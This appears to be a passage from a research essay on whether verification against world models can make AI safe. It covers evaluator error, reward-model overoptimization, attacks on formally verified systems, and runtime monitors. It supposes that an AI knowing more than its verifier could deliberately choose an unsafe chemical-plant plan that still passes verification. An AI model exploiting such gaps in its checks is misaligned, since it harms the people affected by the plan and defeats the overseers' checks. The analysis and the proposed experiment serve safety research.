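A more basic objection is that both records leave out the main danger. Let "ideal" be the result that the same evaluator would give with unlimited data. Then

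$$\mathrm{real} - \mathrm{estimate} = (\mathrm{real} - \mathrm{ideal}) + (\mathrm{ideal} - \mathrm{estimate}).$$

Meta-overfitting measures only the second bracket, because the validation and test rows come from the same source. If both sets contained the same kind of wrong label, the gap between their scores could be zero even though every score was misleading.

The objection holds for the headline figures, but some of the cases contain systematic error. The new photographs in the ImageNet replication lowered accuracy but hardly changed the models' ranking. But DARTS exploited the errors in shared-weight scores more than random search did, and one research agent's faulty scoring code made every solution look perfect. The harm varied greatly with the kind of error and the strength of the search, and these few cases aren't enough to estimate how the harm would grow.

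Learned evaluators provide more direct evidence, much of it discouraging. In both Kurutach's and Gao's experiments, real performance fell while the predicted score rose. But their evaluators were neural networks fitted to limited data, comparable at best to the level 1 world models in the safety proposal. A model audited by experts or derived from physics should have fewer gaps.

Formally verified software may be a closer match, since attackers search hard for its weaknesses. Ammann points to seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof can't rule out such an attack if its model omits those properties.

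Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions that could be wrong. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI system might have an accurate model when the verifier doesn't. It might know about the reaction missing from the verifier's model of the chemical plant, and it could then select the unsafe plan on purpose.

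Ammann accepts that verification shifts trust onto the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants better tools for people to audit these. The programme also plans monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs. In the chemical plant, a monitor would help if the pressure rose slowly enough for someone to shut the plant down.

Researchers could adapt Gao's method by treating a detailed simulator as the real world, writing a simpler world model that omits a known interaction, and letting optimizers of increasing strength search for plans that pass verification in the simpler model. The share of selected plans that are unsafe in the simulator would show how the risk grows with the strength of the search. Repeating the experiment with more data and the same omission would show how much of that risk is due to sampling error.
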